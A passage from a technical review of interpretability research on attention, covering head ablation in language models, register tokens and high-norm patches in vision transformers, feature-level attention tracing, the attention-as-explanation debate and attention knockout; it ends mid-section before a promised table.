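On Gemma-3-27B the result was reversed. Ablating 20 heads chosen by attention alone reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, but ablating 20 chosen by LOCOS left it at 0.369. This may be because LOCOS compares each head's output directly with the final answer direction, even though later layers may transform that output first. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, which closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads. When they ablated only a few, ordinary LOCOS did more damage than either the corrected version or attention alone. The direct comparison therefore explains only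 part of the reversal, and attention in this model seems to carry information about which heads matter that the projected values don't capture.

The type of ablation may also favour attention. Replacing the query changes where a head attends, so it should do the most damage to heads that attend selectively. This possible bias makes LOCOS's success in the other models more impressive, but it also makes the evidence about low-scoring heads harder to interpret.

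### Heads that write from outside the passage

Gema and colleagues considered the objection that their main result is circular. LOCOS picks heads that push up the answer's logit, so disrupting those heads ought to lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. In response, they ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing strongly to the correct answer, but mainly from outside the passage. Retrieval stayed near its normal level, much as it did when they ablated random heads.

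If the description is right, this is a case of contribution without effect. But a head that attends to the passage and lowers the answer's logit also gets a negative score, as Gema and colleagues note in an appendix.

The scaling in the formula makes this second kind of head likely to dominate the bottom of the ranking. With a 12-token passage in a text of 3,000 tokens, LOCOS divides the total contribution from outside the passage by 249. A head that contributes 5 to the answer from outside the passage and 0 from inside it scores −0.02. A head that contributes 0 from outside and −0.5 from inside scores −0.5, so it ranks much lower. In the worked example, one of the strongest retrieval heads draws 93% of its total contribution from outside the passage. The sign of the score therefore shows which region contributes more per token, but it is weak evidence of which contributes more in total.

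The test doesn't separate heads that suppress the answer from heads that write from irrelevant positions. If many of the bottom 50 were suppressing the answer, disrupting them probably wouldn't harm retrieval, and the result would reveal little about the other kind.

Even for heads that write the answer from outside the passage, the ablation is a weak test, because it replaces their attention weights but not their values. If the new weights are uniform, the 12 passage tokens together get 0.4% of the attention. A retrieval head that gave them 40% before the ablation loses 99% of the passage's contribution to its output, while the output of a head that already attended widely hardly changes.

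It is also unclear how uniform the new weights are. The keys still depend on the input, and an attention sink has a key that attracts almost any query, so a head that normally attends to a sink may keep doing so when given an average query. Gema and colleagues expect the average query to spread attention almost evenly, since it no longer depends on the input. The appendix on implementation instead describes setting the queries to zero, which would make every score equal and the weights exactly uniform. The two procedures could affect a head that attends to a sink quite differently, because taking attention away from the sink can make the head write more than usual.

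A better test would keep the attention weights as they are and replace only the value contributions from outside the passage.

### Contributions that later layers erase

Logit contributions describe what a head adds to the residual stream, but later layers can remove it. *Summing Up the Facts* cites a demonstration by Rager and colleagues, *An adversarial example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023), which studied gelu-4l, a small language model with four layers. A head in the first layer writes information to the residual stream, and several heads in a later layer remove much of it. Rager and colleagues call this memory management. The residual stream has limited room, so clearing information that only the layers in between need may help the model.

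Direct logit attribution measures what a head writes, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the head. Suppose an early head adds 3.0 to the "dog" logit and later heads respond to its output by subtracting 2.8. Direct logit attribution correctly reports contributions of 3.0 and −2.8, which sum to 0.2. But the later heads lower the logit only because the early head raised it, so removing the early head eliminates both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.2.

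Direct logit attribution can also miss a head whose output favours the answer only after a later MLP transforms it. Gema and colleagues point out that a linear correction such as the tuned lens can't recover such contributions in general, because MLPs are nonlinear.

They compared LOCOS with activation patching. For the patching, they copied one head's output from a run with the passage into a run where the passage was missing or scrambled, and measured how much the correct answer gained relative to the strongest alternative. Both methods placed most of their top heads in the upper layers, but their top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. That is more overlap than expected by chance, since these models have hundreds of heads, but it leaves most of each list unconfirmed by the other method.

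Some of the disagreement in Gemma-3-12B concerns heads in the first layer, which LOCOS ranks highly and activation patching doesn't. Later layers may erase or transform what these heads write, in which case their high scores are misleading. Alternatively, the heads may matter only in combination with others, which patching one head at a time can't detect. Gema and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. Since ablating 50 of the heads that LOCOS selects together destroys retrieval, they recommend treating the selected heads as a group that matters collectively, without assuming that each head matters individually.

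## Background tokens that store information about the whole image

By the middle of a vision transformer, attention may have copied a lot of information about the dog into the vector at a grass patch. A later head that attends to this patch then picks up information about the dog, even though its attention map shows only a bright spot on the grass.

### High-norm patches and registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigated bright spots in the attention maps of vision transformers, often in empty areas of the picture. It focused mainly on DINOv2, a family of models that learn from unlabelled photographs. In the largest DINOv2 model, the output vectors at these spots were roughly ten times as long as the others. These high-norm patches made up 2.4% of all patches, or about six of the 256 in a 224-pixel image. They emerged around layer 15 of 40.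 They appeared only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

High-norm patches tended to look very much like their neighbours, as patches of sky or lawn do, so the model could discard their local detail and lose little information. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes, each taking a single token as input, to find out what the vectors contained. The table gives the probes' accuracy.

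| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| The patch's own position | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |

The high-norm patches carried much more information about what was in the photograph and less about their own position in it, and they were worse for reconstructing their own pixels. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store and retrieve information about the whole image.

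High-norm patches differ from ordinary patches only in degree. A high-norm patch's position could still be predicted from it far better than chance, so it had kept some local information. Ordinary patches were nearly as good as high-norm ones for predicting the ImageNet class, so they must also have contained a good deal of information from elsewhere in the image.

As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, which start from the same learned vectors for every image. The model can write to them and read from them in every layer, and it discards them at the end. The high norms moved from the patches to the registers. A probe on a single register identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in a matching model without registers. The attention maps also became smoother. LOST, an object-finding method that compares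 patch features, correctly located an object in 55.4% of one set of photographs, up from 35.3% without registers.

A long vector, a bright spot on an attention map and stored information about the whole image often occur together, but they don't have to. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on more models and found patches with unusually long vectors in some small ones. In DINOv2-L, the second-largest size they tested, they saw strong bright spots at positions whose vectors weren't unusually long. This may be because they measured the vectors that leave the last layer, while the last attention map depends on the vectors that enter it. In DINOv2-L, the longest vectors get shorter within that layer.

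Long vectors at these positions also don't necessarily make large contributions. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, Darcet and colleagues saw the high-norm patches clearly in maps of the keys and queries but not in maps of the values. They suggest that the value matrix maps whatever makes these vectors unusual to zero. If so, the unusual part attracts attention but adds nothing to the head's output. They based the observation on looking at example maps and left the explanation to future work.

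A vector with a high norm does not always contain information about the image. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained probes on the registers of an image generator. Accuracy was about 2% for the registers with the highest norms and about 90% for some with moderate norms.

### Adding registers without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms to a small set of MLP neurons. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. This moved the high norm to that patch, and the CLS token's attention moved with it. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

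They then added one blank token to the sequence and moved the high norms there, without retraining the model. The attention maps became clean, and OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 still classified 71.3% of ImageNet images correctly. When they set the neurons to zero without moving the high norms to another token, accuracy fell by about 20%. The model therefore depends on having a high-norm vector, but that vector doesn't have to be on a background token.

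It is less clear why the model depends on the high-norm vector. In DINOv2-L, a probe on the added token predicted the ImageNet class with 84.5% accuracy, the same as a probe on the original high-norm patches and well above the 73.3% for a patch at the centre of the image. These probes show that the class information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Jiang and colleagues report that an attention bias, a fixed term in the attention computation, can replace the token. They also found that one artificial token could roughly reproduce what four trained registers add in the last attention layer (a cosine similarity of 0.83), and they suggest that the registers' main role may be to hold large activations. If so, much of the 20% drop could come from losing something like an attention sink, and less of it from losing the stored information.

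They also added a register to the image encoder of a vision-language model, LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, but did not pass the register's output to the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. If the register absorbed the information that the high-norm patches had held, the language model either didn't need that information for those tasks or could get it from other patches.

### What the CLS token uses in the last layer

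Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that registers do supply image-specific information in the largest DINOv2 model. They set out to test a common assumption about attention maps, which is that the CLS output is a weighted average of patch features and the map shows the weights. Registers add a second part to the sum:

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{j \in \text{patches}} a_j v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

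A map drawn over the image shows only the weights in the first sum. If its colours are scaled to the patch with the largest weight, it looks the same whether the patches together receive 90% of the attention or 5%.

Lappe and Giese compared four DINOv2 models with registers, which have 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters. In the last layer, the CLS token's attention went mostly to patches in the two smaller models and more to registers in the two larger ones, although the split varied greatly between images in the largest model.

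Since registers might have short value vectors or merely repeat what the patches supply, Lappe and Giese also measured what each group contributes. They set the last layer's attention to registers to zero, which gave a CLS output based only on patches, and then did the reverse. To compare each restricted output with the normal one, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of $X$ be the normal output for one image, and each row of $Y$ the restricted output, with the average over images subtracted from both. Then

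$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\;\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the similarity between each pair of images in the model's output, so CKA measures how closely these similarities match between the two outputs. A value of 1 means they match exactly, apart from overall scale.

In the two smaller models, the patch-only output matched the normal output almost perfectly. This match got much worse as the models grew, and in the largest model the register-only output was the closer match. A constant bias couldn't produce this result, because subtracting the average over images removes anything that is the same for every image.

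In a second test, Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the normal outputs for 1,000 images, one per ImageNet class, and applied it to the restricted outputs. It did poorly on the patch-only outputs of the two larger models. This shows that the patch contribution can't replace the normal output when the rest of the system stays fixed. Lappe and Giese also take it to show that the class information doesn't come from the patch features. That goes a little too far, because the classifier wasn't trained on patch-only outputs, which might contain the same information along other directions. Darcet and colleagues' probe, for instance, reached 65.8% on ImageNet from one ordinary patch of the largest DINOv2 without registers.

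Lappe and Giese also give an example of one image for which the largest model's attention map over the patches looks clean, but the cosine similarity between the patch-only output and the full output is −0.0092. Together, the patches therefore have a contribution weight near zero unless their summed contribution is many times longer than the full output. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch isn't this large for every image. A contribution at right angles to the output could still matter for a particular class.

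Registers start out identical for every image, so any information they hold about the photograph must have come from the patches in earlier layers, directly or through other tokens. The last attention map can't show which patches supplied the information about the dog, so the results don't mean that the model ignores it.

### Why registers can look the same for every image

Other researchers had claimed that high-norm tokens don't depend on the image, because their vectors are almost identical from one photograph to the next. Lappe and Giese found the same in registers. The longest register vector in the largest model had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. But a few huge entries can produce that figure. If every image shares a component of length 100 and also has an unrelated component of length 3.3, the cosine between two images is

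$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 3.3^2} \approx 0.9989$$

The small component could still distinguish the images. Normalisation scales the huge entries down before the attention block computes keys and values, and the value matrix can give them zero weight.

### The CLS token as a register

The CLS token can store information in much the same way, because it is present from the first layer and the residual stream carries its vector forward. In DINOv2 models without registers, Lappe and Giese compared the length of the vector that the patches add to the CLS token in the last layer with the length of the existing CLS vector. In the largest model, the existing vector was far longer and already resembled the final output. In the three smaller models, the CLS vector changed sharply in the last layer.

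An attention map of the largest model's last layer therefore describes a small correction to a nearly finished vector. Lappe and Giese recommend building future models without registers and without a CLS token in the hidden layers, so that the final output has to come from the patches. They haven't tested whether this would reduce accuracy. They acknowledge that it wouldn't be enough by itself, because the model could go back to storing information in background patches.

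### Background patches that resemble the CLS token

Registers also leave another pattern in place. Shi, Yu and Yang, in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, score each patch by the cosine similarity between its final vector and the CLS token's. They then check whether the highest-scoring patch falls inside the box that people have drawn around the object. For comparison, they use ResNets, which are convolutional networks with no CLS token, and take the average of all final features in its place. These are the percentages of images in which the top patch was inside the box:

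| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Images alone (DINO) | 71.1% | 45.3% | – |
| Images and captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

Registers removed the high norms but did not raise the score.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to "lazy aggregation". Image labels don't include the object's location, most photographs contain many background patches, and attention lets any patch use information from any other. They argue that under these conditions a model learns the easiest solution, which is to spread information about the object into background patches and build the CLS vector from them. The score rose only from about 0.42 to 0.44 during training, so whatever causes the pattern acts early.

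They tested both parts of the account. Training a model with 28-pixel patches instead of 16-pixel ones lowered the share of background tokens by about 10% and raised the score from 0.44 to 0.52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

The window result supports the idea that long-range attention spreads information into the background. The patch-size result is harder to interpret because larger patches change much more than the share of background. They also reduce the sequence from 196 patches to 64, and each patch covers about three times the area.

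Neither result shows that the CLS token gets its information from the background. The score measures similarity, not attention or contribution. Two vectors can be similar because one contains information from the other or because both contain information from the same dog patches. The final patch vectors are also computed too late to influence the CLS token.

The comparison with ResNets isn't quite fair either, because a ResNet's average is made from the same features that the score compares with it. A location with strong features therefore pulls the average towards itself, whereas a CLS token has its own vector and needn't resemble any patch. The score also needs to be compared with chance. If the boxes cover 40% of the average image, a patch chosen at random would fall inside 40% of the time. A score of 42.7% would then mean that similarity to the CLS token gives little information about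 where the object is, and wouldn't show a preference for the background.

Shi and colleagues also changed how the model forms its global vector. For each entry, their method averages only the patches whose features change least under a smoothing filter. This raised the label-trained model's score from 42.7% to 55.1%. In a caption-trained model, the method's best setting reached 56.2% ImageNet accuracy, compared with 55.8% for ordinary attention pooling. A model can therefore classify about as well when its global vector stays closer to the object's patches. The original model may still have used background positions, but using them doesn't seem necessary for accuracy.

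### Masking pixels and blocking late tokens

Shi and colleagues' main evidence from an intervention is the masking experiment described earlier, in which they masked more than half of the patches, starting with those most similar to the CLS token, and the model lost no accuracy. They cite this result as support for the claim that the model relies on background evidence. Taken literally, the result counts against that claim, because removing evidence that a model relies on should reduce its accuracy. It fits their account only if the information came from the object and the background positions merely stored it.

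The experiment can't confirm that version, because the masked positions stay in the sequence and can still store information about the dog. Masking may even make them better places to store it, because it makes neighbouring patches identical, and Darcet and colleagues found that DINOv2 reuses patches that look like their neighbours. The model could be using those positions more after masking than before.

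To test whether the CLS token needs the late vectors, researchers have to keep the pixels unchanged and block the token from attending to those positions in later layers, for example with attention knockout. The three interventions in the table below test different things.

| Change | Original pixels | Position available as storage | What no loss of accuracy would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the pixels | Gone | Yes | The model can do without the local content |
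| Remove the token from the input | Gone | No | It can do without both the content and that position |
| Block the CLS token from reading the position in late layers | Present | Yes, but not for direct reading by the CLS token | It can do without direct late reading from that position |

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove one patch token at a time from the input and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. They count it as a sign that the model relies on an irrelevant cue, such as a watermark, if patches outside the object's box have more influence on average than those inside.

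They remove the token because a grey or blurred square is itself an unusual input, and a model may react to the square instead of to the missing content. But removing the token also removes a possible storage position, so a large effect from a background patch needn't mean that its pixels were misleading the model. A small effect is ambiguous too, because the model may store the same information in a nearby background patch. Removing patches one at a time can't detect this substitution.

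Altering tokens early in the network can have nearly the same effect as masking pixels. Jiang and colleagues tested this on photographs with misleading words written across an object. CLIP chose the written label in 50.5% of cases. Masking the text's pixels reduced this to 7.6%, and moving the high norms onto the text's patches while leaving the pixels intact reduced it to 7.5%. The neurons involved act early in the network, probably before much information about the text has spread to other positions, so the same change in a late layer might have done much less. The result also supports the idea that a patch with a high norm loses most of its local content.

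### Tracing a late token back to the image

The medical image classifier in *SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) computes its class scores from a weighted sum of the last patch vectors instead of a CLS token, so every score splits exactly into one contribution per patch. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang point out that the location of an influential patch token still doesn't identify the part of the image responsible for its influence, because attention has already mixed information between patches.

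Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows this mixing through the attention weights. It averages each layer's weights over the heads to get a matrix $A_\ell$, then mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the part of each vector that the residual stream carries forward. The results are multiplied across layers:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\cdots\tfrac{1}{2}(A_2 + I)\;\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1 + I)$$

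Each row of $R$ estimates how much each input position contributed to one final token.

In the first layer of a hypothetical two-layer model, a grass patch gives 0.6 of its attention to the dog and 0.4 to itself, while the dog patches attend only to the dog and the CLS token only to itself. In the second layer, the CLS token gives 0.8 of its attention to the grass and 0.2 to the dog. If the residual stream counts for half of each layer's output, the grass vector after the first layer is 30% dog. The final CLS vector takes 0.4 from the grass position and 0.1 directly from the dog, so rollout gives the dog 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.22 and the grass 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The last attention map alone would give the grass four times as much weight as the dog.

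Like attention weights, rollout ignores the value vectors, so it can give a large share to an attention sink that adds almost nothing. It also assigns a fixed, arbitrary half to the residual stream. That is much too low in the last layer of the largest DINOv2 model, where the existing CLS vector far outweighs what the patches add.

Relevance propagation starts from a chosen output, such as the "dog" logit, and works back to the pixels. At each step it divides an output's score among the inputs in proportion to what each one added. If an output has a score of 5 and its two inputs added 6 and 4, they receive 3 and 2. Unlike rollout, this can account for the values and for the chosen class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf adapted it to vision transformers in 2021. Their method multiplies each attention weight's relevance by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, keeps only the positive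 results, and combines them across layers much as rollout does. There is no single natural way to divide a score among the inputs to the softmax or the normalisation, so the map depends partly on the rules the researcher chooses.

SAP-ViT trains a separate network to estimate what a final patch vector contains beyond its own input patch, then looks for input patches that resemble this estimate. However, one term in the loss rewards the estimate for resembling the patch's own input vector, so the method might match a grass token full of information about a dog to other grass patches instead of the dog. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang describe the result as an approximate attribution that may not recover the true causal contributions.

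Changing the image is another way to trace where a token's information comes from. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve a chosen output of the model. SEAMS uses a mask to select the pixels to keep, replaces the rest with blurred and distorted versions, and adjusts the mask until the output stays close to the original. The output can be a class probability, the CLS vector or the patch vectors, and the same photograph gave different masks for each. In principle, it could also be the vector at a single lawn position. If the mask then kept the dog and discarded the lawn, that would be good evidence that the token had come to represent the dog. The method can miss sources that duplicate one another, because it needs to keep only one of them.

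Trędowicz and colleagues evaluated their masks with insertion and deletion tests, which reveal or remove pixels in order of importance and track how the model's prediction changes. They report results competitive with existing methods. A mask scores well on these tests if it finds pixels that matter to the prediction, so the tests don't check whether a method has traced a particular late token correctly. Jiang and colleagues' technique could check this more directly. Researchers could use it to move a high norm onto a chosen patch of lawn, which should erase most of that patch's local content, and see whether the tracing method still traces the patch's token to the lawn's pixels.

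## What sets the attention weights, and what changing them does

A grass patch that has absorbed information about the dog can affect a later head through both its key, which helps set its attention weight, and its value. An attention map shows the weight, but not which information in the key or query produced it.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A score before the softmax is the dot product of a query and a key, which are both linear functions of normalised residual vectors. If each vector is a sum of parts, the score is a sum with one term for every pair of parts. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain individual scores. Its parts are features, which are directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each residual vector from a few directions in a large dictionary.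 Many of these features respond to a recognisable idea, such as the name of an aunt or uncle.

Leaving out bias terms and the error in rebuilding the vectors, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_a \sum_b \alpha_a\,\beta_b\; f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_b$$

- $\alpha_a$ is the strength of feature $a$ at the query position $i$.
- $\beta_b$ is the strength of feature $b$ at the source position $j$.
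- $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the features' directions.
- $f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_b$ measures how well the head matches the two features, whatever the input.

Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs raised the score and which lowered it.

In this way, a background feature in the query can direct attention to an object. Suppose the CLS token attended to the lawn in an earlier layer, so its vector now contains a "grass" feature of strength 2 as well as an "animal" feature of strength 1. Each dog patch contains a "fur" feature of strength 3. Let the head's match, with the scaling included, be 0.25 for grass and fur and 0.09 for animal and fur. Each dog patch then scores

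$$2 \times 3 \times 0.25 \;+\; 1 \times 3 \times 0.09 = 1.50 + 0.27 = 1.77$$

If the grass patches score 0, the 40 dog patches get a total weight of 0.60, as in the main example. Removing the "grass" feature from the query lowers each dog patch's score to 0.27 and their total weight to 0.25, so the map is bright over the dog mostly because of that feature.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends with another "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Their earlier method held the attention weights fixed, so it showed only that the answer came from the first "Sally". The feature pairs suggest that the relevant heads attended there because they respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then scaled down the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", only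 in the part of these heads that computes the attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

In another prompt, the model has to say whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they do not. Both groups read broadly similar features at "banana", including generic noun features. Much of the information about whether the colour is right therefore seems to lie in which heads attend, rather than in what the "banana" token contains. Suppressing a "yellow" feature in the queries and adding a "red" one shifted attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from yes to no.

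A pair of features can explain a high score without explaining a high attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that kept those other scores low. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take the other scores into account. They split a query or key into pieces according to which earlier component wrote each piece and which direction of the head's query-key matrix it lies along. They then remove the most influential pieces one by one, recalculating the softmax over all positions each time, until the chosen weight falls below a threshold.

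An earlier version used a linear substitute for the softmax and a coarser split. On a task in which Gemma-2 2B must identify who received something, it traced the model's attention to an average of 688 components, while the new version traced it to 87. The threshold applies to one head's attention weight, so a piece can meet it without affecting the model's answer. Franco and colleagues removed some of the pieces separately and found that they often had a measurable effect on the task.

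### Rhymes, countries and objects

A head's output may not include the information that directs its attention. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing heads and applies it to an induction head in the same Claude model. Induction heads continue patterns. If B came after A earlier in the text, then at the next A the head attends to B and makes B more likely. This head matches sounds, so at "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream". The largest term in the attention score pairs an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, in the query, with a line break after an "ee" sound, in the key. The head writes only that a line break comes next, so an analysis of its value contributions would find the line break but miss the rhyme.

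Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The largest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia at "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The word attracted attention because of this stored information, and a background token in an image, such as a patch of lawn, might do so for the same reason.

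In test sentences, this head usually attended from a country to a city that didn't belong to it, so Luger and colleagues suspected that a mismatch was responsible here too. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. But the median weight across 51 other African countries was only 0.27, so a mismatch explains only part of the original weight.

In a vision transformer, a useful thing for attention to depend on would be whether two patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to predict this from the patches' residual vectors $x$ and $y$:

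$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\left(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Apart from the constant $b$, the part in brackets has the same form as an attention score, so a head could in principle compute it. On DINOv2-Large the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". It did almost as well on other models trained with DINOv2's method, and less well on CLIP and a classifier. On MAE, a model that learns to fill in missing patches, it was right for 76.3% of pairs, barely better than the baseline.

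Li and colleagues say that this signal guides attention, but their evidence is weak. In two examples from the middle layers, the correlation between the probe's score and the attention weight was 0.16 and 0.20, so the score accounts for at most 4% of the variation in the weights. A head that simply attends to neighbouring patches would also produce some correlation, because neighbouring patches are more likely to belong to the same object.

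They also took the part of each patch's vector that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of an image. Performance at outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2% and DINOv2's training loss rose, so the shuffled part contains something useful. But that part feeds into values as well as queries and keys, so the experiment doesn't show that the harm came from misdirected attention. The researchers say they haven't established a causal link between the signal and performance on other tasks.

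### The dispute over attention as explanation

Knowing what produced an attention weight doesn't tell us whether the output depends on it. In 2019, several researchers tested this by changing the weights and leaving the values alone. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a review is positive, the prediction is

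$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on word $t$ and $\theta$ is a learned direction.

They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word and the change in the prediction after deleting it. Across datasets, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 with deletion.

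Then they changed the weights, in some tests by shuffling them at random and in others by searching for the most different set that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". An alternative set highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Random shuffling changed this prediction by a median of only 0.006.

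The algebra shows why such alternatives are often easy to find. With the vectors fixed, new weights $\tilde\alpha_t$ give exactly the same prediction whenever

$$\sum_t (\tilde\alpha_t - \alpha_t)\,(\theta \cdot h_t) = 0$$

This is a single condition on all the weights together, and the average film review in one of their datasets had 179 words, so many different sets of weights can satisfy it. In the dog photograph, moving attention from one grass patch to another with the same score would satisfy it.

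Jain and Wallace argued that if very different weights give the same prediction, the weights are equally plausible as explanations. They reasoned that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this assumes an explanation has to be exclusive. In their view, a pattern may still explain a prediction even if another pattern would have given the same one.

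They also objected that Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, with the rest of the model fixed, so the model might never compute such weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending differently. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the resulting weights performed less reliably than those learned in ordinary training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later applied the same training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but couldn't produce clearly different weights.

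Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that an alternative attention pattern doesn't change what happened in the original run, where the learned weights and the vectors together produced the output. But it does undermine the usual reading of a heat map, which is that the prediction needed attention on the highlighted words.

The choice of recurrent networks also matters. Before the attention layer, such a network may already have added information about "waste" to the vector at "was", so moving the weight from "waste" to "was" needn't remove that information. In support of this, Jain and Wallace found that the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. A transformer also mixes information between positions, but it has many attention layers, so results from a single layer just before the output don't carry over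 directly.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They tested recurrent networks, networks that mix information only between neighbouring words, and models that don't mix it at all. In one group of recurrent networks, the final attention layer weighted whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text. For these networks, neither removing the most attended sentence nor separately removing a random one changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the most attended sentence.

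They then removed items in order until the decision changed. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ordering the items by gradient found a smaller decisive set than ordering them by attention for over half of the texts. The gradient here measures how the probability of the chosen class would change if an item's weight rose. Because the output layer is linear before its softmax, the gradient for item $j$ is

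$$p\,(s_j - \bar{s}_j)$$

where $p$ is that probability, $s_j$ is the item's score for the chosen class, and $\bar{s}_j$ is the average of its scores for all classes, weighted by their probabilities. For a given text, this ranking depends only on the items' vectors and not on their individual attention weights, yet it did much better than the weights alone. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight gives something close to the item's logit contribution, measured against the other classes. That ranking often needed slightly fewer removals still.

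### Attention knockout, step by step

Attention knockout applies the same kind of test to a transformer. Geva and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to study how language models recall facts. It blocks chosen routes between positions:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of its answer, $p_1$.
2. Choose the source positions to block, the target positions that will no longer receive anything from them, and the layers in which to do this.
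3. Run the model again. In every head of those layers, add minus infinity to each score between a target and a blocked source, which makes the weight exactly zero after the softmax.
4. Let the rest of the model run and record the new probability of the same answer, $p_2$. The relative change is $(p_2 - p_1)/p_1$.

As in the dog example, the softmax then rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to 1, whereas setting weights to zero after the softmax would leave the sum below 1. If the blocked positions had a total weight of $A$, rescaling multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-A)$, which is a factor of 10 if $A$ was 0.9.

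Leaving a gap and rescaling the remaining weights both affect the measurement. A gap tends to shrink the head's output to a size that the rest of the model may never have encountered, which is why Serrano and Smith rescaled. But rescaling increases the contributions of the remaining positions, and the measured effect includes the model's response to that increase.

Knockout leaves the values unchanged only in the first layer where it is applied. It changes the vectors at the target positions, so later layers compute different queries, keys and values from them.

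### Routes from the image to the answer

Two studies used knockout to follow information through vision-language models. Both blocked attention before the softmax, so the remaining weights rescaled. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs. A language model then compared the objects in the descriptions produced with and without blocking. An F1 score of 1 means the two lists of objects match, but the score reached only about 0.8 even when blocking made almost no difference, mainly because it was sometimes unclear what counted as an object.

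Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used six kinds of short-answer question, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal. They kept only questions the model answered correctly and blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

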